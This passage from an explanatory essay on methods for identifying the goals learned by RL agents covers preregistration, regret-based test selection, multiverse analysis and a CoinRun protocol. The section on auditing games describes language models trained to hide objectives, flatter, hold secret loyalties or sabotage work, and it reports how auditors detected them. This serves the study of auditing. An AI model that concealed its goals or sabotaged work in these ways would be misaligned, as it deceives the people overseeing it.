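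Landy and colleagues then reran all 64 sets with a similar number of people from another survey firm. The effects in the two rounds had a correlation of 0.92. So the same materials mostly gave the same result with new people, though new materials could reverse it. Likewise, an agent may behave consistently over thousands of episodes in four mazes and still behave differently in a fifth.

Weak teams don't explain the variation. Knowing which team designed a set did not help predict its effect, and the overall results barely changed when the researchers dropped the 18 sets that outside raters thought least informative. Despite the variation, the researchers could still answer the questions by averaging over all the designs. The combined evidence supported two hypotheses and failed to support the other three.

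The researchers also asked 141 scientists to predict the results from the materials. The average predictions correlated with the actual effects at 0.71, and the scientists could partly predict which designs would give larger effects for the same hypothesis. An experienced researcher may therefore be able to choose favourable materials before collecting any data.

These numbers do not carry over directly to mazes. Psychologists have to turn vague concepts such as trust into questionnaires, and two teams may end up measuring different things. In a maze, everyone can agree on whether the agent reached the cheese. A researcher can also run the same agent in every variant, which is impossible with people because they get tired and remember earlier variants. Both differences might make results vary less between maze designs than between psychology studies. But Landy and colleagues restricted the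 teams to brief online studies and recruited them through their own professional networks, which probably made the designs more alike. The comparison fits written tests of language models best, because they closely resemble the psychologists' scenarios.

Directly measuring how much the choice of test levels affects conclusions about learned goals would take fairly few resources. Several teams could receive the same trained agents and a neutral question, such as "what does this agent pursue?", and build their own test levels without seeing one another's.

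### Fixing the plan first

Researchers who preregister a study record their plan, usually in a dated public archive, before they collect the data. For a test of a learned goal, they should list the rival goals, the behaviour they expect from each goal in each kind of variant, what counts as a fit, and which episodes they will exclude. They should also specify which result would count against the goal they favour. Alex Turner's prediction about straight-line distance did not include this.

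Preregistration still lets researchers choose the variants, so a plan can specify ten mazes that all suit the same goal. It is also easier to get around with simulated agents than with people, because a researcher can run an agent in a few hundred levels without reporting it and then register the results as a prediction. Researchers can prevent this by registering the plan before they train the agents that the test will use.

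The plan takes time to write and may contain mistakes, though researchers can correct these openly. In the first round of the study by Landy and colleagues, a coding error left out one of the two conditions in one set of materials. They collected new data for both conditions about two months later and said so. They also note that nobody has yet shown that preregistration reduces bias. The case for it is mainly reasoning about how selection distorts evidence.

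### Letting a rule choose the variants

A declared generator is a program with published code and settings that produces test levels at random, so the researcher cannot pick individual levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested each agent on 256 levels from such a generator. Some of these levels were impossible to solve. The researchers kept them and used agents trained only on levels of the test kind to show the highest score that could be expected.

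The researcher still designs the generator, choosing the size of the mazes and where objects can appear. Many of the levels will be uninformative, so the researcher also needs to fix a rule beforehand for removing them, such as keeping only mazes with a decision square.

A researcher can avoid sampling by testing every combination in a grid, as Brown and Young did with their 276 pairs of objects. The researcher then chooses only which features the grid includes and what values they take. The number of variants grows quickly with the number of features, and five features with four values each make 1,024 variants.

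Researchers can also choose variants by a fixed criterion, such as regret, which is the gap between the best achievable score in a level and the agent's own. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used regret to select training levels. If an agent ignores the cheese and goes to the corner, its regret is highest in levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so researchers can find these levels by selecting for high regret, without naming the proxy goal. In their corner maze, ordinary training prevented this failure only when about 10% of levels had the cheese away from the corner, while every regret-based method they tried prevented it with 1%.

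Researchers could use the same rule to find revealing test levels, but the rule requires a good estimate of the best achievable score. In Keys and Chests, the simpler estimate was the highest score any run had achieved in the level so far. High scores rarely happened by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimate was misleading, and one regret-based method did worse than random sampling. A version that calculated the best score exactly did much better. Researchers also can't use the rule to find kinds of levels that the generator never produces.

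Levels chosen for high regret also cannot show how often an agent fails, because they are the ones where it does worst. Regret doesn't distinguish one proxy from another either, because it measures failure by the intended goal. A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin has the same regret whether its goal is to go right or to reach the wall. Researchers making an identity claim should instead choose tests by how strongly the rival goals' predictions disagree, as in Amin and Singh's greedy rule. The rule that Kleine Buening and colleagues use also avoids impossible mazes, because no policy falls short of the best possible score where every policy fails.

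### Held-out variants, full records and multiverse analysis

Researchers can also split the variants into an exploratory set and a held-out set. They watch the agent in the exploratory set, word the goal as they like, and then test the final wording once in the held-out set. If they revise the goal after seeing the held-out results, that set becomes exploratory too, and they need a new one to test the revision.

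A random split protects only against overfitting to particular levels. Both halves come from the same generator and may involve the same agent, so a description can pass the check and still be wrong for other kinds of maze or for agents trained from other seeds. Holding out some agents and one whole kind of variant is a harder test. A generator can produce the extra levels with almost no effort, but training new agents can take a lot of compute.

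Reporting every variant is the easiest of these measures. A program can save each version of the environment with its date, its settings and what the agent did. The record doesn't constrain the researcher, but readers can use it to count the attempts. Some disputes would remain about which early versions were real tests and which were broken.

In a multiverse analysis, researchers repeat the study under every defensible combination of choices and report all the results. Suppose a maze study could use two rules for excluding levels, three ways of scoring a run, two ways of treating an agent that gets stuck and two sizes of maze, which makes 24 combinations. The researchers might find that the agent prefers the cheese in 20 of them, and that the other four all use large mazes. A single result could not show this pattern. The researchers can rescore existing runs, but they need new runs to test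 a different maze.

Many of the 24 results reuse the same episodes, so they are not independent confirmations. The researchers also decide which choices are defensible, and padding the list with slight variations on a favourable choice will make the result look robust. Landy and colleagues argue that using separate teams provides a wider test than varying the colours, symbols and timing of one basic design.

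### Goals that somebody else trained in

The designs so far make a description of a goal more trustworthy, but nobody can check that description against the agent's real goal, which is unknown. In blind identification, one group trains a goal into a system and a second group tries to identify it without being told. The second group's success rate measures how well its method works.

Marks and colleagues introduced a version called an auditing game in 2025. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how four human teams investigated a language model with a hidden objective. Its makers had trained it to exploit systematic biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and to conceal this.

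Human investigators can play such a game only once, because they then know the answer. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a later version in which AI agents, which can start afresh each time, replaced the human teams. A single agent could talk to the model, search the training data and use tools to examine the model's internal activity, and it found the objective in 13% of attempts. Agents often fixated on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. These rates may be too high because the researchers also used the game while developing the agents, although they took steps to avoid overfitting.

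A single game also tests only one hidden goal. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. An investigating agent with ordinary chat access identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs, and the best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. The results varied greatly between behaviours. With chat alone, the agent identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17. When it could also read transcripts from an automated testing program, it identified the animal welfare behaviour in 37 runs and the deference in 41. A study of either behaviour alone would have given a misleading ranking of the two methods.

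Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the models, covering six behaviours, but their main results include those same behaviours. Their scoring rule is also generous, since the investigator makes ten guesses and succeeds if any of them is right. If each guess independently had a 5% chance of matching by luck, at least one of the ten would match about 40% of the time. Real guesses overlap, so the true rate could be much lower. Running the investigator on models without the behaviour would measure that rate.

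*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included such controls in a game with five models, three trained to sabotage work at Anthropic and two left benign. A human auditor, working with about 2,100 transcripts from an automated tester, classified all five correctly within two hours. Someone guessing at random would do this one time in 32, or one time in ten if they knew there were three saboteurs. However, the game gives little evidence about false alarms, because it had only two benign models, and classifying both correctly is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%.

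The automated tester's own report and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but the averages hid it because all five models often behaved oddly. The auditor found this evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. So researchers who test many variants should publish the individual results as well as the average.

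Success in these games shows that a method can find implanted goals, but not how often it would find goals that arise on their own. An implanted goal is certain to exist, and its makers can usually state it in a sentence, whereas the agents trained in Monster Gridworld had an interest in shields that lay somewhere between two simple descriptions. The investigators in most of these games also knew that there was something to find. Treutlein and colleagues made detection easier still by not training their saboteurs to hide. Results also depend on how researchers implant a behaviour. The best tool in *AuditBench* found over 80% of the behaviours in models trained on documents about those behaviours, but offered much less help with models trained on example conversations.

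Maze researchers could borrow the method with little effort, because it is easy to train one agent to seek cheese and another to seek the corner. If a test can't tell these two agents apart, researchers should not use it on an agent whose goal is unknown.

### Room for discovery

Researchers who fix everything in advance could miss what they hadn't thought of. Mini and colleagues studied an agent that in some runs reached neither the cheese nor the corner, and a plan that listed only those two outcomes would have had no category for those runs. A strict plan can also keep a team using a test that the team already knows is bad.

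These designs still allow exploration, but they require researchers to keep the results that suggested an idea separate from those that test it. In a large-scale study, Landy and colleagues noticed patterns in the first round of data, registered them as predictions and tested them in the second round. A second round may take an afternoon with small simulated agents, but retraining large language models is often too expensive, so researchers may have to settle for held-out scenarios and a weaker claim. An exploratory result is also worth publishing by itself if researchers label it as exploratory, and it may be enough to support an existence claim.

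A plan should also include a category for goals that are not on the list, as the protocol below does.

### A protocol for CoinRun

The following plan tests what an agent learns when the coin is always at the far right. The rival goals are "get the coin", "go right" and "go to the end wall", with a fourth category for anything else. "Go right" includes a mere habit of pressing the right-hand key, which this plan doesn't distinguish from a goal.

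A generator makes two kinds of test level. Ledge levels have a solid end wall and a coin on a side ledge, well off the usual route. Open-wall levels have no coin, and the agent can pass through the end wall. Before any agent runs, a program removes levels in which the ledge or the end is out of reach.

In ledge levels, the researchers record whether the character touches the coin or the end wall first. In open-wall levels, they record whether it goes through the wall or stays beside it for 100 steps. Every other outcome, including death, counts as "neither", and they exclude no episodes afterwards. They then classify each agent:

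- **Get the coin:** it reaches the coin first in at least 70% of ledge levels.
- **Go right:** it reaches the end first in at least 70% of ledge levels and goes through the wall in at least 70% of open-wall levels.
- **Go to the end wall:** it reaches the end first in at least 70% of ledge levels and stops at the wall in at least 70% of open-wall levels.
- **None of these:** it does anything else.

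The team first explores with two agents and 100 levels of each kind. It corrects errors, adjusts the ledges and logs every version. It then publishes the plan, the generator and the random number that will produce 200 new levels of each kind. The team waits until these are published to train 20 new agents with the coin at the far right.

It also trains 15 reference agents, five for each rival goal, on levels in which the three goals conflict. A colleague applies the classification rule to these agents without knowing which goal each was trained on. If the rule misclassifies more than one, the team reports that the test failed and draws no conclusion about the 20 agents. Even a perfect score is compatible with an error rate of up to 18%.

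The 20 agents play 8,000 test episodes in all. With a standard deviation of 0.2 between levels and again between seeds, the standard error of an average is about 0.05, mostly because of the seeds. Training 35 agents is the main expense. The published table might look like this, with invented figures:

| Policy | Ledge: coin first | Ledge: end first | Ledge: neither | Open wall: goes through | Open wall: stops | Open wall: neither |
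|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 agents, coin always at the far right | 6% | 84% | 10% | 79% | 10% | 11% |
| 5 agents rewarded for the coin | 89% | 3% | 8% | 38% | 35% | 27% |
| 5 agents rewarded for going right | 5% | 86% | 9% | 88% | 3% | 9% |
| 5 agents rewarded for reaching the wall | 4% | 87% | 9% | 6% | 84% | 10% |
| Script of random rightward moves | 5% | 51% | 44% | 54% | 0% | 46% |

The script does not seek the coin but still hits it in 5% of ledge levels, so the 6% in the top row does not indicate an attraction to coins. Beside the table, the team lists the class of each of the 20 agents. Suppose 16 go right, one seeks the wall, none seeks the coin and three fit no category. The team can then say that agents from this procedure usually go right rather than seek the coin or the wall, at a rate of 80% (95% confidence interval 56% to 94%).

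That claim covers only training in which the coin never moves. Training a second group of agents with the coin placed at random in 2% of levels, as Langosco and colleagues did, would show how quickly the result changes. The team should also publish randomly chosen videos of the three unclassified agents, which are the most likely to be pursuing a goal that nobody listed.
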